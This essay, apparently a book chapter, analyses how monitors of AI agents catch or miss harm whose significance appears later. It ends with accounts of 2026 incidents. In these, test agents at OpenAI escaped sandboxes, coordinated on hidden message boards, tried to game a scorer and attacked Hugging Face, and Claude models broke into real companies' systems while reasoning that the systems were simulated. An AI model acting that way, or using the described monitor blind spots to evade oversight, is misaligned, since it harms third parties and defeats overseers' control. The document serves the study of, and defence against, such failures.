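Only 17% of the monitor's first flags fell in the window, partly because it judged the user's messages as well as the agent's. It often flagged the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment, but the window opens with the agent's reply, one message later. When the researchers counted only the scores at the agent's own messages, the share rose to 41%.

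Most of the other early flags were on preparatory steps, like message 14 in the example. The researchers examined 21 flags, from three monitors, that came more than one message too soon. Eighteen were on preparatory steps, two were on steps that were already harmful, where the label was probably late, and only one had nothing harmful before it. If the window opened four messages sooner, the two-stage monitor's share would rise from 50% to 63%, and with 16 extra messages it would reach 86%.

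The trajectories that end in refusal are the best argument for the stricter score, which marks a monitor down for flagging harm too early. For 548 of the harmful trajectories, the researchers copied everything up to the agent's first harmful commitment and had Gemma write a refusal instead. The two records are identical up to that point, so in the terms of Xu's bound there is no difference to detect, and no monitor could tell from the shared text whether the agent was about to help or refuse. A monitor that flags the harmful trajectory early would also flag the one that ends in refusal. The penalty can still seem odd, because an operator might welcome an early flag if message 14 reveals the user's plan.

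For most of the models tested, monitors that rated the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the trajectories that ended in this early refusal. The full-history monitor that rated the requests together flagged 95% of these trajectories when it ran on Gemma 4. It gave the refusal itself an average score of 9.3 out of 10, since an agent that declines because the requests look like fraud says so in its refusal.

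Whether these are mistakes depends on what the operator wants to stop. The user in these trajectories did ask for something harmful, and Pramod and colleagues accept that a monitor has grounds for suspicion. They object that the agent was about to do the right thing by itself, and a person now has to spend time on the case. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. In one case, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the monitor's score passes the threshold at the request, before the agent has done anything. The same evidence appears in runs that end in a refusal.

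An early flag can also be a false alarm. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor with 847 fixed rules on the work of coding agents. The monitor flagged 86% of the runs in which an agent did something harmful, but only 23% of those flags came at the first harmful step or within three steps after it. Flags placed at random would have achieved 24%. More than three-quarters of the monitor's alerts were false alarms, raised on harmless code in runs that happened to turn bad later. The monitor therefore caught only about 20% of the harmful runs in time ($0.86 \times 0.23$).

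A run may also contain nothing to flag before a certain point. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied harmful code that reached a system in fragments. Its detector flagged almost no runs before the first fragment arrived, and according to the paper, an earlier alarm would have been a guess. At its most sensitive setting, the detector flagged 99.1% of the bad runs, typically six steps after the first fragment.

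The exact percentages for the harm window deserve some caution. A second AI model, from another company, marked the opening of the window in 40 trajectories and chose the same message as Claude in 27 of them. The timing results exclude 105 of the 1,164 harmful trajectories with split requests because Claude found no concretely harmful action in them. Gemma also had access to the harmful goal while it was writing, and sometimes acted on it before the requests called for it. The trajectories are fixed, so they can't show what happens when a user changes tactics to avoid the monitor.

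A monitor with a 10% false-positive rate would be hard to use in practice. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that catches 96% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest raises more than 100 false alarms for each harmful conversation it catches. When the false-positive rate was limited to 2%, five of the six combinations of main Gemma monitor and attack type had no workable threshold.

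### Keeping track of the task

A monitor that rates each new message may judge every small oddity too minor to report, even when it can see the earlier messages. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, built a stateful monitor that keeps a running total of these oddities. It is meant for agents that gradually stray from their assigned task, for instance by reading files that nobody asked them to read.

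Before the run starts, a language model lists what the task requires and what would show that each part is done. After every step, the model fills in a fixed set of fields about what the agent did. An ordinary program turns these into three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how far the agent has moved from its permitted role, from the user's goal, and from the evidence available to it. The program combines the three into one score for the step, $u_t$, and adds this to a running total, $s_t$:

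$$s_t = \gamma s_{t-1} + u_t.$$

The step's score is a weighted average of the three numbers, plus an extra amount if all three are above 0.4. The factor $\gamma$ sets how quickly old deviations fade. The monitor can raise an alarm because one step is bad enough or because the total is high enough. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and every step deviates by 0.1, the total is 0.1 after one step and about 0.65 after ten, so an alarm set at 0.5 would go off even though no single step came near it.

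In a preliminary test, the researchers tried nine measures of single steps with three models. The best combination reached an AUC of 0.73. Scores for role, goal and evidence, taken from the worst point of each completed trajectory, reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of history, because the single-step measures looked at different things, such as how uncertain a model was about the next word.

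The main test used 248 trajectories of about eight steps each, from desktop tasks, financial questions and queries to hospital records. In 81 of them, the agent drifted from the task at a marked point. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was above 93% in all three areas, whether GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filled in the fields. The monitor raised no alarm on at least 95.8% of the harmless runs, but there were only 80 of these, so a single false alarm noticeably changes the percentage.

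In another 87 trajectories, which were harder to catch, each step fitted the task, but the agent left required work undone, relied on weak evidence or carried on after it had finished. With GPT-4o, the monitor scored 98.4% on the desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows whether a job is complete. But across all combinations of model and area, the median was 18.2% and the lowest score was zero. In financial and hospital work, an agent that is padding out its work looks much like one that is carefully checking it. He and colleagues argue that changing the threshold can't supply evidence that the environment doesn't show. More history alone doesn't always help either. General-purpose judges caught almost none of these cases, whether they saw one step, three steps or the whole record.

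These scores count an alarm at any step as a success, so they don't measure whether it came in time. Comparing the monitor's timing with the others' would require a test like the harm window.

Monitors can also forecast violations. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses the kind of task and the agent's current state to estimate the probability of a later violation. It detected 94.7% of violations with a false-positive rate of 11.8%, and gave 3.7 steps of warning on average. An AI judge without context detected 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. The test was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the forecaster's detection rate extends down to 83%. Xu's bound applies to forecasts too, so an early step that is equally common in good and bad runs doesn't improve them.

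### What watching and halting can enforce

Computer scientists identified a limit on programs that monitor other programs long before there were AI agents to monitor. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered a monitor that checks each step a program is about to take and can intervene only by halting the program. The monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

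Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation shows in a finite record. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of runs that the rule allows, $\sigma$ a run, and $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps. Then the rule must satisfy

$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma.$$

Any run that breaks the rule does so by some particular step, and no later steps $\tau$ can undo the violation. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property.

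One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor halts the program when it next tries to send something. Reading the file was harmless when it happened, and became important only because of the attempt to send. Because the monitor recorded the read, it can enforce the rule despite this delay, without having to flag the read as suspicious.

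A live monitor can therefore handle delayed relevance if somebody knows in advance which combination of steps to forbid and the monitor can stop the final step. Knowing in advance is usually the hard part, as it was for the summariser who had no reason to report missing clocks. A precise rule can also be too broad. For example, an operator who tries to prevent leaks by forbidding all messages after a file has been read will also block many harmless messages. Schneider points out that a stricter rule always enforces a looser one, and that the strictest rule allows nothing.

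Suppose a rule says that a customer who pays must eventually receive the service. No finite record can show a violation, because the seller may still deliver later. Halting the seller's program wouldn't help, because then the service would never arrive. Adding a deadline makes a violation visible, but a monitor that can only halt programs still can't enforce the rule, because the deadline will pass even if the program is halted. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if violations show up in a finite record, and even that isn't always enough.

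A similar problem arises when a later step would correct an earlier one. Suppose an agent may delete a database as long as it restores the data before finishing. A monitor that can only halt the agent has to forbid the deletion, because the run could end right afterward, perhaps in a power failure. It has to do this even though most agents would have gone on to restore the data.

Some rules can't be checked from one run. For example, whether one customer's data has influenced another customer's answer depends on what the system would have answered if the data had been different. Schneider's result excludes such rules, and the models in Xu's experiments faced the same difficulty when they had to spot a leak that only a second run would have exposed.

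Later researchers have given monitors more power. Basin et al. (2012) mention designs that can insert or suppress actions as well as halt a program. Such a monitor could, in principle, restore the deleted database, but it would still have to decide what to do based only on the steps so far.

When an agent's actions matter only because of later events, a monitor's options depend heavily on who controls those events. Suppose an agent publishes an office's holiday rota, and a month later a burglar uses it to choose an empty building. If the agent had to take the last step itself, a monitor with a good memory could let it publish the rota and block that later step, but the monitor can't stop a burglar. The operator can either forbid the agent to publish any rota, including those no burglar will ever read, or accept the risk. An AI monitor that estimates probabilities may distinguish risky rotas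 from safe ones better than a fixed rule does, but it still has to decide on the day of publication.

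## Summaries that join separate conversations and sessions

A monitor that reads a whole conversation still starts the next one with no record of the last. If a user makes seven related requests in seven conversations, the monitor sees only one request at a time, as a stateless monitor does. The messages that pressed Lasse Collin to share control of XZ Utils posed the same problem.

Nobody can read millions of conversations side by side, so someone has to group them into larger units, such as everything one user has done, and summarize each unit briefly enough for a model or a person to read.

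### From single interactions to one user's record

Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the company's answer. In its example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which produces fake clicks to defraud advertisers.

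The company usually monitors interactions with a classifier, a model that scores each one for known kinds of harm, and then counts each user's high scores. Suppose the classifier rates every click 2% likely to be harmful. After 300 clicks the average is still 2%, and the user has no high scores. Adding up the scores doesn't distinguish this user from an honest tester, who would have the same total after 300 clicks. The company would need to look at what each of them clicked on, which the scores don't include.

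Hierarchical summarization keeps some of this information. It adapts the recursive book summaries to records of AI use and has two stages. First, a model summarises each interaction, meaning one input to Claude and the resulting output. The interaction may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, while the summary has a few hundred. The summary follows a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the language used.

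Hundreds of these summaries fit into a model's context window. In the second stage, a model reads them together, usually all those for a single user, and writes a report on the types of use and the harm they might do. If 300 summaries all describe clicks on adverts, the pattern is fairly obvious. If they describe clicks on every part of one unfinished website, the user is probably a tester.

Staff still need to know which reports to read, so the summariser's instructions define several tiers of harm, with examples, and the model assigns one. It also cites interactions that represent the pattern it describes. Reviewers can then check the originals, which is important since the second-stage model works only from summaries and its conclusion may be wrong.

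The instructions also ask the model to flag obvious harm that the tiers don't describe. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and parts for explosives, which the tiers didn't mention. Apart from deliberate tests, the most harmful behaviour the team found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Grouping by user creates a new boundary between users. Another Anthropic system, Clio, groups similar interactions from many users to find broad patterns, while hierarchical summarization examines individual users in more depth.

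### What the quality checks measured

Anthropic's staff compared a varied sample of first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They rated each summary's accuracy and completeness as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No", and counted the top two ratings as good enough for judging harm. Sumers and colleagues found that 96% of the summaries were accurate enough and 98% were complete enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries, so current models may well do better.

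These raters considered a summary complete if it captured everything important in the interaction. Suppose an agent tidies up a company's backup settings and excludes a folder that contains only temporary files. "Cleaned up the backup settings, as requested" would be a good summary. Three weeks later, in a separate session, another agent moves the customer records into that folder. Neither agent has done anything obviously wrong, but the company no longer has a backup of its customer records. The second-stage model can't detect this because the first summary doesn't name the folder.

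Raters could therefore give every summary full marks and the system would still miss the problem. A test for this failure would need pairs of interactions like these two, and would check whether the decisive detail is still there after both stages. Yun and colleagues built similar pairs for fiction, each with a setup and its payoff, but they told the model which setup to watch.

Such a detail is less likely to survive here than in the book summaries. Wu and colleagues' model cut each chunk of a book to about a fifth of its length, whereas reducing a 300,000-token interaction to 300 tokens leaves only a thousandth.

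Joining summaries should work much better for evidence that accumulates over many interactions than for evidence that appears in only one. If a user has 300 interactions and 2% of the summaries have serious omissions, about six summaries are unreliable, but a click farm would still show up in the other 294. The folder appears in one interaction, so if that summary omits it, no other summary will include it.

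The second-stage reports are harder to check because they contain more interpretation. Anthropic's reviewers read the report first. If they agreed that it showed a possible violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other interactions. Sumers and colleagues say the reports were highly reliable. This procedure is good at finding false reports of violations, but it is less likely to find a report that makes a harmful pattern seem innocent, because a reviewer who sees no cause for concern has no reason to read the original interactions.

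### A test on computer-using agents

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an independent test in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They gave agents 52 harmful tasks on an isolated computer, with up to 15 steps for each. A monitor judged the agent's behaviour during the run, and they counted the monitor as successful if it labelled the task malicious at any point.

In the paper's revised version, monitors caught an average of 77% of the harmful tasks, and hierarchical summaries raised the rate by up to 13%. In the first version, the average was 72% and the gain was at most 4%.

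The first version reported a smaller gain of 3.9 percentage points (two more tasks out of 52) because it tested the summaries with an older monitor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on agents that used the same model. The revision added Claude 4 Sonnet as a monitor, and the summaries helped it more. So the value of summarising seems to depend a good deal on the model that does it, and both of these models are now old.

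The average rose from 72% to 77% between the two versions because the agents and monitors changed, not necessarily because monitoring got any better. The lower figure matches the results for six agents watched by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest monitor in the study. The higher figure matches the results for nine agents and four monitors.

One task involves delayed relevance within a single run. An agent copies pictures into a folder so somebody can later upload them without permission. A monitor that saw only the agent's commands classified this as ordinary file management. When it also received the instruction and the agent's written reasoning, it classified the task as malicious, because the reasoning showed that the agent had been told to transfer the files stealthily. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both agent and monitor, this extra text raised the detection rate from 63.9% to 75.0%.

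The test doesn't show whether summaries can connect separate sessions, because each task was a single run. It also doesn't measure the false-positive rate, because all the monitored tasks were harmful. Tian and colleagues wrote harmless versions of the 52 tasks, but they used them to find out whether an agent had refused the originals for safety reasons or because it lacked the ability to do them.

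### Monitoring agents inside OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies also monitor the agents their own staff use. OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 that it was using its most powerful model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, to check nearly all of its internal coding agents' work. The monitor reads the whole conversation afterwards, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning. The company sends more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes.

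SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests. That is about seven alerts a day, so people could read each flagged conversation in full. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. OpenAI says a faster monitor could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

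The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels. This is reassuring about behaviour that looks wrong to the person who sees it, but less so about delayed relevance, because employees don't report a step that looks fine. As OpenAI described the system, it judges one conversation at a time, so it would probably pass both of the sessions that left the customer records without a backup.

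Anthropic's system has changed several times in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that the company's coding agent produced for more than 90% of employees. Each check covered the agent's earlier actions in the run as well as the latest one. If the system samples actions independently at 10%, the chance that at least one check in a run of 50 actions includes the first action is

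$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.995.$$

An early action will therefore almost certainly be reviewed again, often several times, with more of the later record in view each time. This handles delayed relevance within one run quite well, and it takes much less work than checking every action.

These checks produced about 10,000 flags a week. Another model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. In tests, the first monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic runs that contained subtle attacks, and 98% and 100% of two smaller sets. Anthropic had not tested the false-alarm filter or the system from end to end.

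Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that by April the company had moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and two monitors. One reads what the agent writes, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompts, for a sample of the traffic and for everything the first monitor flags. Each flags about 1% of the traffic it checks. A second stage discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts and uses hierarchical summarization to pick out the most worrying cases. Researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week. The system covers most but not all use of agents inside the company, and Anthropic says that its protection depends significantly on models not knowing its details.

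In one simple test, the company's staff put five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's real traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them. The second stage also missed two real incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both immediately, so they weren't cases of delayed relevance. Neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrated on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

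The order of the stages also matters. In the 2025 system, a model summarised the interactions before anyone judged the overall pattern. In the internal system, a monitor judges each transcript first, and the summariser receives only flagged transcripts that pass the filter. This saves a lot of work and makes sense when the harm is visible within one transcript. But if two sessions each look harmless, the summariser receives neither and can't connect them.

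In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. The change followed incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has now added a classifier for attempts to escape the test environment. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had acknowledged in April that reviewing transcripts afterwards can help only if the damage is reversible.

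According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, citing the recent incidents.

### Plans that span sessions

An AI model carrying out a harmful plan too long for one session would have to pass the plan from each session to the next, because a new session normally starts without any memory of the others. Even within one session, an agent that fills its context window continues from a shortened version of the record. Anthropic argued in February that these limits make a complex plan hard to sustain without somebody noticing.

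The argument is that to pass on a plan, the model has to put it somewhere other sessions will find it, such as in code or an internal message. Software monitors this text, or employees read it in the course of their work. If a large amount of unusual text reached hundreds of sessions over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it. Most routes to a catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible, so people would have time to step in. The first attempt might also fail, or make the model behave so erratically that people noticed.

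The chance of exposing a plan can depend heavily on how many sessions it involves. Suppose, for illustration, that each session that receives the text has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plan. The chance that at least one session does so is about 95% with 300 sessions and about 5% with five.

This calculation also assumes that readers will find the text unusual. If its significance depends on something that hasn't happened yet, 300 readers may all overlook it. Anthropic accepts that models might exchange text that monitors can't interpret, but considers the remaining risk low, partly because recent models often struggle to write complicated codes.

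The April update makes a related argument about repetition. If sessions can't coordinate, each one has to decide separately whether to do something harmful. Suppose there are $n$ good opportunities and the model takes each with probability $p$. The chance that it acts exactly once is highest when $p = 1/n$, and is then

$$P(\text{exactly once}) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1},$$

which approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, as $n$ grows. So even at this rate, the model has a 63% chance of acting either never or at least twice. Anthropic concludes that a model that acted once would probably act again, which would give the monitors another chance to catch it.

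I don't think the 63% supports this conclusion, because more than half of it comes from cases where the model never acts. At $p = 1/n$ with many opportunities, the model never acts in about 37% of cases, acts once in 37% and acts more than once in 26%. In the cases where it acts at all, it acts only once about 58% of the time. A second chance is unlikely with a model that acts very rarely, so the argument works better for one that misbehaves more often. If a model acts three times on average, about 84% of the cases with any harmful act have more than one.

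Anthropic deliberately trained a model to misbehave only after it had worked across several contexts. Its audit for assessing models didn't detect the problem, but Anthropic says its monitoring of the model's behaviour did. This is some evidence that monitoring agents as they work can catch faults that a test of separate conversations misses, at least when the final behaviour is recognisably bad.

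METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6 that was nearly identical to the sabotage section of the February report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use.

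Anthropic's argument applies to plans, which have to pass from one session to another. The missing backup involved only a setting that one of the two agents had left behind, with no plan and no message between them, so the argument does not cover accidents of this kind. Anthropic also excludes "honest mistakes" from the threat that its April update assesses.

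## AI test incidents of 2026 whose early signs were understood late

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that an AI model could hardly pass a harmful plan through hundreds of sessions without somebody noticing in time to step in. Events at OpenAI that summer tested part of this argument. Agents there began leaving one another notes in mid-May, and an internal team saw some of this activity about two weeks later. In July, about six weeks after the team saw it, agents used a similar message board to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

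The attack began during a routine test in which OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it away from the internet and from other agents. But all the agents could fetch software packages from the same internal server.

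### From the first notes to the attack on Hugging Face

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says agents first wrote a file to this server on 20 April. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it couldn't open, and it left a file on the server while looking for a way to reach them. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone seeing either file at the time. An impossible task looks like a fault in the training material, and usually is. Impossible tasks mattered later because agents given them tended to keep looking for workarounds. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on the message board.

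The first real message dates from 12 May. An agent that lacked a file wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. They posted with login details that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages, so they didn't have to break into anything. Anyone who had read the notes that week would have seen requests for help with missing files. The notes became important because agents went on to share ways of reaching the internet. OpenAI also thinks training reinforced the habit of using improvised channels, which probably made the idea more obvious to the agents in July.

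By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI hasn't said how the team interpreted this or whom it told. In hindsight, the team had seen both the barrier between agents and the barrier around the sandbox fail.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the run and worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but scanning a network is fairly ordinary in a hacking test. The attack two weeks later also depended on a message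 board and a route out through the server.

On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and it stopped working. After another alert on 5 July, responders opened a security incident and found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and brought up a new server. Tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication, although responders had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that replacing the server wiped the board, but only as a side effect.

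Within about a day, agents got back online through a different flaw, and by the evening of 8 July they had a new message board. On 10 July one of them posted Hugging Face users' login details, which were already exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's chronology lists no alert between the restart and 19 July.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the incident affected its data. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity caused by a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, but they still had no reason to connect the attack with Hugging Face.

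On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they made the connection by comparing it a week after the attack ended.

### What the agents were doing on the message board

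OpenAI invited the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

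The purpose of the board changed quickly. The agent that started it had concluded that its task was impossible and used its first message to ask for ideas. Most early messages were questions or requests. By 10 July most were about ways to fool the program that scored the test, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 60% concerned the attack on Hugging Face. A reviewer who read the board on its first evening would have learned that isolated agents were talking to each other, which was reason enough to act, but would not have learned that they would attack another company.

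The agents don't seem to have planned the attack at the start. Within hours they had found a way to generate the answers the test required. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

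METR and Redwood also searched the records for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. Staff could therefore learn about the board only from the records or from its side effects, such as the overloaded server.

### Whether OpenAI could have acted sooner

OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have". The blog post's wording is better supported, at least for the signs from late May onwards.

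The signs failed to prevent the attack for different reasons:

| Sign | Main reason it did not lead to effective action |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks and first notes, April to mid-May | True delay: they looked harmless and became important through what agents did later |
| Message board and internet access, late May | Signal apparently not passed on to the people who later needed it |
| Network alert, 27 June | Responders identified the activity but let the run continue |
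| Administrator control, 5 July | Missing context: the leaders in charge did not know about the message board |
| New message board and attack, 8 to 13 July | No monitoring of the agents' reasoning in these tests |
| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | Missing context: each company had part of the evidence |

Only the first row is delayed relevance in the strict sense. A note asking for a missing file gives no hint of an attack two months later, and stopping every run with an odd file in it would stop a great many. But from late May, the evidence showed that agents were doing things the test environment should have made impossible, which was recognizable as a problem without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face.

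The later signs were arguably ambiguous, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses and some alarming activity is normal. In early July, OpenAI repaired the flaw it had found, but the agents then got out through another that nobody knew about, so even a perfect repair of the first flaw would not have stopped them.

But this justifies the repair more than the restart. By then, agents had spent about six weeks helping one another get online, and a team with that information could have expected them to try again, whatever flaw they used. METR and Redwood's first records of the July agents begin on the evening of 7 July, so keeping the tests off that week would have prevented this attack. Stopping the affected training in late May might have done more, because the model behind most of the attack trained while the first message board was running.

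People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how clear the signs were, which is a good reason to be cautious about the mid-May notes. This bias is a weaker excuse for 27 June, when responders correctly identified the message board without knowing what would follow.

The total number of incidents could also have hidden a worsening trend. OpenAI went back over the records of a training run that contributed to the main model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data, had risen sharply.

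OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of its internal coding agents and of many important training runs, but not of these tests. The company says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since some agents discussed what they were doing quite openly. But this was a test on a known case, and OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its retrospective searches for this sort of behaviour.

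An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the run. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That conclusion fits July, when no alert came for 12 days after the restart. In June the alert worked, but the decision made after it was wrong.

METR and Redwood could not assess that decision because OpenAI's response was outside the agreed scope of their work. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) complains that OpenAI's own report contains little reflection on the company's decision-making or safety culture. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

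Some of OpenAI's changes address the problem of 27 June. Responders to the most severe alerts now have 30 minutes to show that an alert is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The June alert was genuine, so this rule would have called for a pause if OpenAI had graded the alert as severe enough. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it plans to require staff to escalate unauthorised coordination between agents.

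OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. It also removed the shared package service from the research environment and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

### Anthropic searches its old tests

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the stored records of its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. It stopped all such tests the same day, after finding the first suspicious transcripts. By 24 July it had found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents involved six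 of 141,006 runs.

In each case, Claude gained access to the real systems of an outside organisation. The earliest of the three was in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

In the tests, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. This description was wrong because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other. In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In another run, an internal research model broke into a company's system, later concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

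The remaining run shows how context can be split between organisations. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry's security system detected and automatically removed it. Anthropic had a complete record of where the package came from, but didn't know that the record was worth reading.

Before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic had no reason to search for test runs that had used the internet, because both companies believed that the tests had no connection. Anthropic then searched broadly enough to find all three incidents. A search only for break-outs like OpenAI's would have missed them, because OpenAI's agents had exploited unknown flaws to get out, whereas Claude had used a connection that somebody had left open.

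Each transcript already showed the harm when the run ended, although the reason to look for it came later. A monitor told that the test should be offline could have flagged the first contact with a public address. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the logs live or reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. Missing monitoring and a false assumption therefore explain these incidents better than delayed relevance does.

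Checking only a sample of transcripts afterwards, as Anthropic did for most tests, works badly for rare events. If a reviewer samples one run in ten, an incident confined to a single run has a 10% chance of being in the sample. For the incident that took four runs, the chance that at least one is included would be

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34.$$

### The incident that the first search missed

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found more transcripts from tests with internet access, which the July search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems, and which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In its September assessment, Anthropic explains that it had used AI agents to search for the relevant records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose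 quickly.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with simple signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its view of the incidents it already knew about. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude kept saying it was in a simulation. By September it thought Claude had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. The company said it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

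The new interpretation came from experiments on the stored transcripts. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in its run and gave it clearer evidence that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In another experiment, they showed separate copies of the model the result of a single action each, without the earlier record. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the run.

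This is an unusual case where reviewing a record in pieces worked better. The full record included the model's own repeated argument that nothing was real, which probably biased how it interpreted each new result. Such an argument can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors that review reasoning after the fact, they caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

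In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because an internal model had stopped its attack. When researchers restarted the same run from earlier points, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the original result now looks less reassuring.

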